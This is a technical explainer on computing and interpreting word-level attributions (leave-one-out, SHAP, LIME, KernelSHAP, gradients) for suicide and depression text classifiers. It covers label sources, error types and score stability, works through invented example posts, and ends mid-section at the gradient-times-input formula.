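# Word-level explanations of suicide and depression classifiers: how to compute them, read errors with them, and test them

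## What the classifiers decide and what a word score claims

Suicide and depression classifiers are programs that take in a piece of writing and give a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "suicidal" and "not suicidal". Researchers have built them for public forums, crisis hotlines and hospital records, usually so that someone who can help sees a worrying text sooner. Because the classifiers don't explain their probabilities, developers often add a word attribution for each word. This is a signed number that measures how far the word moved the output toward a chosen label (a positive score) or away from it (a negative one). The scores typically appear on a counsellor's screen as coloured words. The meaning of the colours depends on what the classifier decides, which varies more than the common name "suicide detection" suggests.

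### Texts in, probabilities out

Forum posts are the easiest texts to obtain. In *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media*, Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2024) found that over 80% of the studies they surveyed used Reddit and X. Other studies use text from crisis services. In *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*, Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman (2017) worked with posts of about three sentences from Koko, an anonymous support network that runs inside messaging apps. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) used whole counselling sessions from krisenchat, a German chat service for people up to 25. In *ScAN*, Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022) annotated more than 12,000 hospital notes. Clinicians write these notes, so a word score applies to a clinician's wording rather than that of the person at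 risk.

The outputs also differ. The Koko model labels its input "crisis" or not, and "crisis" includes eating disorders and physical abuse. The krisenchat model chooses among "not suicidal", "suicidal ideation" and "advanced suicidal engagement". The last covers thinking about a method, intending to act and having made an attempt. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) sorts Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation.

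Classifiers can use the same label names but define them differently. Two projects from 2026 grade posts as Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt. In the public competition that *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes, Ideation requires an explicit suicidal expression. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) also counts hopelessness and the feeling of being a burden as Ideation. An invented post reading "I'm just a burden to everyone" would be an Indicator under the competition's rules and Ideation under those in *Beyond the Flag*, so two well-trained models could correctly give "burden" scores of opposite sign for Ideation.

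Most of these systems are fine-tuned transformers, neural networks that someone has first trained on a large body of text and then trained further on labelled examples. The model starts by cutting the text into tokens, the units it reads, each a whole word or a piece of one; "worthlessness" may become two or three. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and a stack of layers (twelve in Boulila and colleagues' models) repeatedly adjusts each list in the light of the tokens around it. This is why a word has no fixed effect: "fine" in "I'm fine" and "fine" in "a parking fine" leave the stack as different lists. A final component, the classification head, turns the result into one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

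p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the head gives 1.2 for "suicidal" and 0.4 for "not suicidal", the probability of "suicidal" is 0.69. With two labels, the gap between the logits (0.8 here) equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are the natural scale for word scores because contributions can add up without being squeezed near 0 and 1, as they are on the probability scale. Going from a probability of 0.98 to 0.99 takes 0.70 units of log-odds, more than the 0.41 needed to go from 0.50 to 0.60, although the change in probability is a tenth as large. With more than two labels, the log-odds of each label depend on all the logits, so a word can raise the probability of "suicidal ideation" just by lowering the logit for "depression".

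Boulila and colleagues' models accept at most 256 tokens, so any text after that point cannot affect the output or receive a word score. An output of 0.69 also does not necessarily mean that 69 in 100 such posts carry the label, because all twelve models were overconfident until the researchers rescaled the outputs.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns whatever its labels record, and the easiest label to collect is the forum a post came from. Haque, Reddi and Giallanza (2021), in *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction*, collected 1,895 Reddit posts and labelled each one suicidal if it came from r/SuicideWatch and depressed if it came from r/depression. The forum is a proxy label, meaning that it stands in for the condition, and a model can learn the habits of the forum instead of signs of the condition. For Krishnan and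 colleagues' work, a psychiatrist read 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch and found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of them, which included worries about somebody else and shared resources. Forum labelling would have marked all 127 as suicidal. The researchers had deliberately sought out the rarer levels of severity, so this proportion, about a quarter, is not an estimate for the whole forum.

Human readers give better labels but take more work. At least three crowdworkers judged each of Koko's roughly 106,000 training posts, with over 95% agreement, and marked about 20% as crisis. Thomas and colleagues had three trained raters apply the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a wish to be dead to an actual attempt, and settle their disagreements by discussion. At Sahar, an Israeli hotline, volunteers labelled chats during the conversations. For *Predicting imminent suicide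 risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025), three psychologists reread 600 of the transcripts. They agreed with the volunteers with a kappa of 0.731 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

"Expert annotation" can still mean one person's reading. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Labels* that a single annotator labelled the 12,759 ScAN hospital notes and a physician reviewed 330 of them. They also found wording about the past in 27.8% of the passages labelled as present suicidal ideation. They argue that such labels record what clinicians documented, which reflects the patient's state only indirectly.

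Questionnaires assess the person more directly. Ibrahimov and colleagues list the standard ones for depression, including the PHQ-9, the Beck Depression Inventory and the CES-D. Researchers choose a cut-off score to turn the results into labels. Each label describes a person, so any given post by that person may show no sign of depression. The same is true of some expert-labelled Reddit collections, because Krishnan and colleagues note that clinicians rated each user's whole posting history. Clinicians' diagnoses are also uncertain. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, cite field trials in which repeated diagnoses of major depression agreed with a kappa of only about 0.20 to 0.39.

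### Depression, suicidal ideation and suicide attempt

Depression is an illness, with changes in mood, thinking and bodily functions that last at least two weeks. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of taking one's own life. A suicide attempt is an act, and a text may report one from last night or from ten years ago. The three are distinct but overlap. Vance, Way and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia*, treat suicidal ideation as a symptom of major depression, in line with the diagnostic manuals, but a person can have depression without suicidal thoughts.

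Many datasets nevertheless treat "depressed" and "suicidal" as mutually exclusive labels. Haque and colleagues' best models classified about 72% of posts correctly on that task. Five years later, with far more data, the individual models in Boulila and colleagues' final system still labeled 17–22% of depression posts as suicidal ideation. Some of that is surely model error, but some must arise because a post showing both has no single right label.

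The class a classifier compares against also changes what a negative score means. Levi-Belz and colleagues compared hotline chats in which staff saw an imminent danger of suicide with chats that showed suicidal thoughts without imminent danger. Language about a specific plan and intent raised the odds that a chat belonged to the imminent-danger group (odds ratio 1.77), while depressive language lowered them (0.81). Because everyone in the comparison was already at some risk, the lower odds do not show that depression protects against suicide. The model also separated the two groups only moderately well. Similarly, "hopeless" may score below zero in a suicide-versus-depression classifier because it is even more common in the depression posts.

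### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a text that the model labels suicidal or depressed and the reference label does not. A false negative is a text that the reference label marks and the model misses. Kshirsagar and colleagues tested their best model on 1,242 posts, 200 of them labelled crisis. The precision and recall they reported (0.82 and 0.77) work out to roughly these counts, a layout known as a confusion matrix:

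| | Model output: crisis | Model output: not crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: crisis** | 154 true positives | 46 false negatives |
| **Reference label: not crisis** | 34 false positives | 1,008 true negatives |

The simpler baseline, a logistic regression on single words, raised only about 16 false alarms but missed about 94 of the 200 crisis posts. Which model is better depends on how false alarms and missed crisis posts affect people.

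When a classifier misses a post, nobody may reach out to the writer, or a person with a suicide plan may get the reply meant for someone having a bad week. False alarms also do harm. At Sahar, a judgement of imminent risk brings in the police or the online child protection bureau, which is frightening for someone who was in no immediate danger and may discourage them from writing again. Krishnan and colleagues add that false alarms affect other people too, because treating every disclosure as an emergency exhausts crisis services. A false positive for depression is less dramatic, but the unwarranted label can stay with a person if an institution stores it.

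The share of flags that are false alarms also rises as the condition gets rarer. If the Koko model kept the same error rates on a general platform where 1 post in 100 was a crisis, then among 10,000 posts it would catch 77 of the 100 crises and raise over 300 false alarms. About four flags in five would be wrong.

With graded labels, whether a prediction is an error depends on the target class, meaning the label being examined. The krisenchat model almost never mistook a suicidal session for a non-suicidal one, but it correctly identified only 65% of the ideation sessions and 72% of the advanced ones, mostly because it confused the two. When the model grades a session with advanced engagement as ideation, the prediction is correct for suicidality but a false negative for advanced engagement, the level that needs the fastest response.

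### Three claims in one number

An invented post reads, "I'm so tired, everyone would manage better without me." With the words blanked out (the baseline), a two-label classifier might give log-odds of −1.5 for "suicidal", a probability of 0.18. An attribution method might then assign +0.9 to "without", +0.5 to "tired", +0.4 to "me", +0.3 to "everyone" and a total of −0.2 to the remaining words. These scores sum to +1.9, and adding them to the baseline gives the full post's log-odds of 0.4, a probability of 0.60. Methods compute such scores differently, and not all guarantee that the scores sum to the change in log-odds. If the tokens are pieces of words, their scores must also be combined into word scores; Boulila and colleagues add them.

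Readers tend to take "+0.9 for *without*" as a claim about the model, the dataset, or the person. The claim about the model is that the word moved this classifier's output toward "suicidal" on this text, relative to this baseline. The claim about the dataset is that "without" is generally associated with the suicidal label in the training posts. The claim about the person is that the writer's use of the word is a sign of danger.

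An attribution method addresses only the claim about the model, and it can be wrong even about that. Claims about a dataset need evidence from many texts, and they generalize poorly to other datasets. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports that in 14 of 16 comparisons, the top ten words for a class in a Kaggle dataset and in a Twitter dataset did not overlap.

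Claims about a person need evidence about people, and that evidence is discouraging. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Only 6–17% of the people the algorithms flagged as high risk later had the predicted outcome. Predicting an event is harder than recognising suicidal language in a post, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of the classifiers described above. But they are a reason not to treat a flag, or the words behind it, as knowledge of what somebody will do.

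Even specialists can easily slip from explaining a model's output to explaining a person's illness. Trelles and colleagues illustrate the value of SHAP, an attribution method that divides a model's output among its inputs by a rule from game theory, with a patient whose high depression risk "stems from" insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%) and treatment history (18%). Those percentages would describe how much each input contributed to the model's output, not how much it contributed to the patient's illness.

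Explanations can be judged by their faithfulness and their plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model actually used, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a human reader. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, makes this distinction and credits it to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. If a classifier relies on "throwaway", Reddit's term for a disposable account, a faithful explanation would highlight that word. A clinician would find this absurd, but the developer needs to know it. An explanation that highlighted "hopeless" instead would look reasonable but hide the fault. Thomas and colleagues found that SHAP ranked self-reference and absolutist words highly, and they took the match with earlier research on suicidal language as validating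 their results. The match makes the ranking plausible, but it doesn't show that the model depends on those words.

### From 2017 to the present

Early work on explaining these classifiers favoured plausibility. Kshirsagar and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a type of model that transformers have since largely replaced. They picked out its important words using its attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the network's summary of the post, and using LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. For comparison, they also took the largest word weights in the logistic regression. An algorithm expanded the chosen words into a phrase, and the researchers measured agreement with people by scoring the phrase's overlap with one that a human annotator had marked in each of the 200 crisis posts. The attention weights had at first concentrated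 on a single word, so the team added a penalty to spread them out and set its strength by human evaluation, so readability helped to shape the weights themselves.

Later systems had the same aim but used different methods. Rawat and colleagues used a transformer on their notes that first retrieves the relevant passages and then classifies the hospital stay. Ben Dayan, Levi-Belz and Gal, in *dual mode explanations for suicide risk detection*, combined SHAP, LIME and two other methods by voting, then mapped the highlighted sentences to psychological risk categories. By 2026 explanation had become part of the task, and the competition with the four risk levels gives 30% of its total score for extracting the phrases that support the chosen level. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), an entry in that competition, argues that a risk score alone is of little use to anyone who must act on a post.

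General language models that receive only written instructions are now an alternative to fine-tuned classifiers, and results so far conflict on which works better. Krishnan and colleagues found that supervised training did not improve on a prompt written by a psychiatrist. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) reports that supervised training did better than prompting at sorting sentences into nine symptoms of depression.

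SHAP and LIME remain the most quoted methods. In Trelles and colleagues' review of 20 depression models, 70% of the studies used SHAP, 15% used LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. The review covers much more than text, with 45% of the studies drawing on health records, 30% on clinical surveys and 15% on EEG recordings of brain activity. It also included only four families of algorithm, none of them fine-tuned transformers. Its percentages therefore describe common practice in depression modelling as a whole, where an input is more often a questionnaire item than a word. Trelles and colleagues also report better accuracy where studies combined SHAP with LIME, which they attribute to more careful research teams, but by their percentages only one of the 20 studies used both.

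## Scoring words by removing them

Most depression studies use SHAP or LIME. Like a simpler method called leave-one-out, both remove words from the text, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. None of the three requires access to the classifier's internals, so a developer can apply them to a logistic regression or a transformer. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the outputs into one score per word. As a result, for the same classifier and text, one method can give a word a score of 0 and another can give it 2.5.

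### A false positive with eight possible outputs

Take an invented post, "I'm not suicidal, just tired", and a made-up classifier that computes the log-odds of "suicidal" as

log-odds = −2 + 5·suicidal + 1·tired − 3·(not × suicidal)

Each word counts as 1 if kept and 0 if masked. "Not" has an effect only when "suicidal" is also present, and then it subtracts 3 from the 5 that "suicidal" adds. "I'm" and "just" have no effect. The full post scores −2 + 5 + 1 − 3 = +1, a probability of 0.73, so the classifier flags the post even though the writer denies being suicidal. If the reference label is non-suicidal, this is a false positive.

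No real transformer reduces to a formula this short, but the formula makes it possible to check every score by hand. Three words matter, so there are eight combinations to look up:

| Words kept (of the three that matter) | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.12 |
| not | −2 | 0.12 |
| tired | −1 | 0.27 |
| not, tired | −1 | 0.27 |
| not, suicidal | 0 | 0.50 |
| not, suicidal, tired | +1 | 0.73 |
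| suicidal | +3 | 0.95 |
| suicidal, tired | +4 | 0.98 |

The fully masked text is the baseline, at −2. The complete post is 3 units above it.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out masks a single word, keeps all the others and subtracts the new output from the original one:

score of word i = f(full text) − f(text without word i)

Masking "not" raises the log-odds from 1 to 4, so "not" scores −3. Masking "suicidal" lowers them to −1, so it scores +2, and masking "tired" lowers them to 0, so it scores +1. The method calls the classifier once for the full text and once for each word, which makes six calls here and 201 for a 200-word post. It involves no random choices, so the scores are the same every time.

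In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used a version of this on film-review classifiers. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased a word, and were especially interested in negative scores, where the classifier did better without the word. One such word was "skip", in a favourable review that urged people to skip work and see the film. The invented post has the same kind of error. Its correct label is "not suicidal", and erasing "suicidal" moves the classifier furthest toward that label.

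Each leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of masking one word. Without "suicidal", this classifier gives the post a probability of 0.27 and would no longer flag it at a threshold of 0.5. But the scores add up to 0, while the post is 3 units above the baseline. The sum is too low because the −3 applies only when "not" and "suicidal" are both present. Masking "suicidal" removes both the +5 and the −3, and masking "not" also removes the −3, so the sum counts the −3 twice.

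Leave-one-out is even more misleading when two words have the same effect on the score. Suppose a second made-up classifier gives +3 to a text with "hopeless", "despairing" or both, and −2 to a text with neither. If a post contains both words, masking either one leaves the score at +3 because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words 0, and a counsellor would see no highlighting on a post whose classification depends entirely on those two words. This can happen in any long post that makes the same point in several ways, so a low leave-one-out score is weak evidence that the classifier did not use the word.

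Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. For the synonyms, that set is both words, so this technique would identify the pair. However, it doesn't measure how much each word contributed.

### Shapley values

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To apply the rule to a text, one masks every word, then restores the words one at a time in some order, crediting each word with the resulting change in the output. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

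In half of the orders, "suicidal" returns before "not", so "suicidal" gets +5 and "not" gets −3 when it returns later. In the other half, "not" returns first and gets 0 because there is nothing for it to negate, and "suicidal" then gets only +2. "Tired" gets +1 whenever it returns. The averages are −1.5 for "not", +3.5 for "suicidal" and +1 for "tired". They sum to 3, which equals the difference between the baseline score and the full post's score.

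Written over sets of words instead of orders, the formula for a text of M words is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the output when the text keeps only the words in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With three words, the shares are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one word and 1/3 for the set of two. For "not", the sets without "suicidal" contribute nothing, {suicidal} contributes −3 × 1/6 and {suicidal, tired} contributes −3 × 1/3, for a total of −1.5 again. Including "I'm" and "just" doesn't change the other words' scores, since a word that never affects the output gets a score of 0.

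For the synonyms, whichever word is put back first gets all 5 units and the other gets 0. Each word averages 2.5, and the two averages add up to the full rise from −2 to +3.

Both methods give "tired" the same score because its effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Their scores differ when two words have an additional effect together. In the first classifier, that effect is −3. Leave-one-out adds all of it to each word's score (−3 and 5 − 3 = 2), while the Shapley value adds half to each (−1.5 and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5). The rule for the synonyms, −2 + 5·hopeless + 5·despairing − 5·(hopeless × despairing), has the same form, with a joint effect of −5. Leave-one-out adds the full −5 to each word's own +5, giving 0, while the Shapley value adds half, giving 2.5.

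Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on a uniqueness result. They considered explanations that take a starting value and add one number for each input that is present, and they asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value plus the scores equals the classifier's output for this text, or Σ φ_i = f(full text) − f(baseline).
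- **Missingness:** an input that the text doesn't contain gets a score of 0.
- **Consistency:** if a classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination of other words, the word's score doesn't fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties, which is a good reason to prefer them for dividing up a whole output, a task that needs scores that add up. But a Shapley value averages over many partial texts, so it doesn't predict the result of any particular edit. Subtracting the 3.5 for "suicidal" from the post's log-odds gives −2.5, an output that this classifier never produces. Subtracting the word's leave-one-out score gives −1, the classifier's actual output without the word. A developer who wants to know whether one word changed the decision should therefore use leave-one-out.

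Computing the scores exactly is impractical for long texts because each set of words needs its own call to the classifier. M words make 2^M sets, which is 32 for the five-word post, about a million for 20 words, and more than 10^60 for 200. Thomas and colleagues describe the SHAP algorithm they ran on krisenchat sessions as considering all possible feature combinations. The theory defines the scores that way, but a session of only 100 tokens would need about 10^30 calls, so in practice a program has to estimate the scores from a sample of combinations or use a shortcut in the model's structure.

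### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and it also works from a sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many damaged copies of one text, then reading the word scores off the linear model. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked through what the standard code does with a text:

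1. List the d distinct words in the text.
2. Make n masked copies (5,000 by default). For each copy, draw a number from 1 to d at random, pick that many words at random and delete them wherever they occur.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the target class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words each copy kept. Its coefficients are the word scores.

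Ribeiro and colleagues write the general aim as choosing the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near the text and Ω penalises complicated explanations. For text, the fitting step becomes a weighted least-squares problem:

minimise over β: Σ_i π_i · (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖²

Here y_i is the classifier's output on copy i, z_ij is 1 if copy i keeps word j and 0 if not, π_i is the copy's weight and β_j is the score of word j. The last term shrinks the scores, but Mardaoui and Garreau found that it hardly matters with the default λ of 1 and thousands of copies of a short text. Ribeiro and colleagues limit an explanation to K words, which they select with a separate regression before fitting the final scores.

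The weights come from the cosine distance between a copy's list of ones and zeros and the original's list of ones. If a copy has lost s of d words, the distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and

π = exp(−distance² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls as words are removed. Its default is 0.25, which the code writes as 25. For the five-word post, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.91, and copies missing two, three and four words have weights of 0.67, 0.34 and 0.09. The weighting is only loosely local, because a copy missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50, whatever the length of the text.

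For comparison, suppose LIME fits the log-odds instead of the usual probability. With enough copies, these defaults then give "not" −1.96, "suicidal" +3.04 and "tired" +1.13 in the invented post. "I'm" and "just" get +0.13 each even though the classifier doesn't use them. A straight-line model has no term for the pair "not" and "suicidal", so the fit spreads a little of the pair's effect over the rest of the text. The five scores sum to 2.47, not 3. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists the lack of a fixed total among LIME's drawbacks, because a reader can't use the sum of the scores to check that nothing is missing.

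| Method | Calls to the classifier | not | suicidal | tired | Sum of all scores | Each synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | one per word, plus one | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, default weights | 5,000 | −1.96 | +3.04 | +1.13 | 2.47 | 1.73 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^M | −1.5 | +3.5 | +1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The LIME score for the synonyms assumes that they also appear in a five-word post. In both examples, LIME's scores fall between those of the other two methods, and the bandwidth determines where. Lowering the bandwidth from 25 to 10 concentrates the weight on copies that have lost only a word or two, which moves the scores toward leave-one-out, to −2.59 for "not" and +2.41 for "suicidal". In one document that Mardaoui and Garreau tested, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 10 and positive above 20. They know of no principled way to choose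 the bandwidth, but they proved that LIME gives sensible answers for simple models. For a linear classifier, a word's score is close to its coefficient multiplied by its value in the text.

Since the settings can change the sign of a score, a study should report them. Munthuli, Pooprasert and colleagues (2023), in *Classification and analysis of text transcription from Thai depression assessment tasks*, fine-tuned a transformer on the spoken answers of 80 people, half of whom had depression, and explained its outputs with LIME through the ELI5 library. Their paper gives LIME's objective and weighting formula, but not the kernel width or the number of masked copies. It also calls the distance in the formula a cosine similarity, which, taken literally, would give the least weight to the copies most like the original. In answers to "How are you these days?", the strongest word for depression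 was "not", with 10.26% of the total weight. The score of a word like "not" depends on how a method treats pairs of words, so anyone trying to reproduce that figure would have to guess the settings that matter most.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if it used different weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the penalty term and weights a copy that keeps k of M words by

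π(k) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M. In practice that means two hard constraints: the linear model must match the classifier exactly on the fully masked text and on the full text. These constraints are what make the scores sum to the output minus the baseline.

With three words, each of the six partly masked copies has a weight of 1/3, and the constrained fit returns −1.5, +3.5 and +1. In longer texts, copies that keep about half the words have far lower weights than those that keep very few or nearly all. For a text of 20 words, a copy that keeps one word or 19 has a weight of 0.05, almost 50,000 times that of a copy that keeps ten. LIME gives high weights only to nearly complete copies, whereas KernelSHAP also gives them to nearly empty copies, which lets it detect the effect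 a word has when its synonyms are absent. Lundberg and Lee stress that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and that the regression does not recover Shapley values with them.

KernelSHAP is exact if it uses every combination. For longer texts it draws combinations at random, with probabilities that follow the weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. In tests on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found KernelSHAP's regression much more accurate than the alternative, averaging over a sample of random orders. Those models were small and artificial, so the size of the advantage may differ for transformers.

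Reports of KernelSHAP settings can also mislead, because the method has two sample sizes, the number of masked copies and the number of background samples. *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*, a 2026 study, used KernelSHAP with 100 background samples from its training data. Background samples supply the values that replace whatever a masked copy has lost, and the program averages the classifier's output over them. With 100 background samples, 2,000 masked copies take 200,000 calls to the classifier. Adding background samples makes the baseline steadier but doesn't cover more combinations of words.

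### What it means to remove a word

For the made-up classifiers, a masked word is a zero. With a real classifier, the developer has to choose how to remove the word. LIME's text code deletes it and closes the gap. Other options are to replace the word with the transformer's mask symbol, set its vector to zeros, or average over substitutes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this choice the value function and think it is often the most consequential one in Shapley methods.

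The substitutes for a removed word can either ignore the remaining words or fit them. In "I'm not ___, just tired", a substitute of the first kind could be any word from the training posts, while one of the second kind would be a word people do write there, such as "sick" or "sad". The two kinds give the same Shapley values only if the words in a text are statistically independent, which they never are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with substitutes that fit, then assume independence to make the calculation feasible. Two studies that report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

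Deleting a word can also change the meaning of the words that remain. Without "suicidal", the invented post becomes "I'm not, just tired". This differs only by a comma from "I'm not just tired", which hints that something more serious is wrong. A transformer might well respond to that new meaning, and the score for "suicidal" would then include the response. Masking more words produces text that nobody would write, which also complicates tests of faithfulness.

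LIME's default code deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so both uses of "not" in "I'm not suicidal, I'm just not sleeping" share a single score, although the first denies suicidal thoughts and the second reports a symptom. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) worked with cancer pathology reports and had LIME score each word in its context instead. That seems the better choice for suicide and depression texts, where negation matters so much, although it raises the number of items to score.

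Words that a developer removes beforehand get no score, just like text past a classifier's length limit. Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2025), in *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, removed stop words (very common words) from Reddit posts before training, then applied LIME and SHAP to find the terms behind suicidal ideation. Stop-word lists often include "not" and "just". Removing those two words would reduce the invented post to "suicidal tired" and raise its log-odds from +1 to +4. The explanation would accurately reflect what the classifier received, but it would show two words with positive scores and no trace of the denial.

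### Scores that change from run to run

LIME and sampled SHAP score words using randomly masked copies of the text, so a second run on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

A Shapley score estimated from random orders depends on which orders are drawn. In any one order, "not" gets −3 if "suicidal" has already been put back and 0 if it hasn't, and the two are equally likely. If a program averages ten random orders, "not" scores −2.1 when "suicidal" comes before it in seven of them and −0.9 when "suicidal" comes before it in three. The standard error is 1.5/√m for m orders, or 0.47 for ten orders, 0.15 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

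The scores in each of these runs sum to exactly 3 because the credits within each order sum to 3. KernelSHAP enforces the same total through its constraints. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough.

Longer texts need more copies. Dhaubhadel and colleagues found that LIME's default of 5,000 copies gave unstable explanations for reports of up to 3,000 tokens. After rerunning LIME several times on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 copies were close to the minimum for repeatable results, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Their classifier was a convolutional network with hundreds of possible labels, so that number doesn't necessarily apply to a suicide classifier. Still, hospital notes and whole counselling sessions are closer in length to those reports than to a three-sentence post. *Causal Explanations of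 Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found the same tendency in logs of business processes. LIME's stability fell as the logged sequences got longer, clearly for a neural network (a correlation of −0.66) and only slightly for a tree-based model (−0.16), while SHAP was more consistent.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of copies grows, but their proof is little help in choosing that number. The number it requires rises with the ninth power of the count of distinct words and includes a factor of e^160 at the default bandwidth. Anyone who wants to know how fast the scores converge has to measure it.

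One measure compares the rankings from repeated runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, runs it R times with fresh random copies and averages the Spearman correlation ρ (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) over all pairs of runs:

consistency = 2 / [R(R − 1)] · Σ_{a<b} ρ(scores from run a, scores from run b)

The formula works unchanged for words. On a long post, the result can look alarming just because dozens of filler words with scores near zero swap places in every run. It therefore helps to check the top of the list separately, since that is the part people read. *ITL-LIME* (2025) uses the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of inputs that two runs both select divided by the number that at least one selects. In one of the paper's settings, standard LIME scored 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. If one run highlights "not",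 "suicidal" and "tired" and the next highlights "not", "suicidal" and "just", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) used Kendall's W, which also runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well ten runs agreed on the ten highest-scoring regions of each image, and got 0.889 for standard LIME. Both figures are examples from data other than text, so they don't set a standard for a crisis post. None of these measures takes the sign of a score into account, so a developer should also count how often each word's sign flips.

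About ten runs should be enough to judge stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) varied the number of runs for LIME and SHAP and found that its estimates changed little, except on one dataset where five runs overstated how far apart the inputs' scores were.

Stable scores can still be wrong, however. Leave-one-out gives identical scores every time and still misses both synonyms. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable too, but this only hides the sampling error by reusing the same sample. Using more copies cannot make different methods agree, because they estimate different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

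The number of copies needed depends first on the length of the text. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 combinations, fewer than LIME's default number of copies, so for very short posts a developer can compute exact Shapley values and avoid sampling noise. For longer texts, a sensible start is to do ten runs of 5,000 copies with different seeds and measure the standard deviation of each word's score across the runs. If the standard deviation for "tired" is 0.2 and the developer wants 0.05, it takes about 16 times as many copies, or 80,000, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. The ten runs already done count toward that total, since their average is roughly as precise as one run of 50,000. If two words' scores still differ by less than the remaining noise, the display should show them as tied.

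## Scoring words from the model's gradients and attention

LIME and SHAP need many calls to the classifier because they use only its outputs. A developer with access to the model's internals can compute word scores with less computation from its gradients or attention weights. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly, and it can be used to compute signed scores much like those of the removal methods. Attention weights are the easiest to obtain, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they explain a model's predictions.

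### Gradient times input

The made-up classifier from the previous section gives "I'm not suicidal, just tired" log-odds of +1, using the rule −2 + 5·suicidal + 1·tired − 3·(not × suicidal). So far each word has counted as 1 or 0, but the rule also accepts numbers in between, so the output has a slope for each word. The slope for "not" is −3 × suicidal, the slope for "suicidal" is 5 − 3 × not, and the slope for "tired" is always 1. Gradient times input takes the slopes at the full text and multiplies each by the word's value:

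score of word i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

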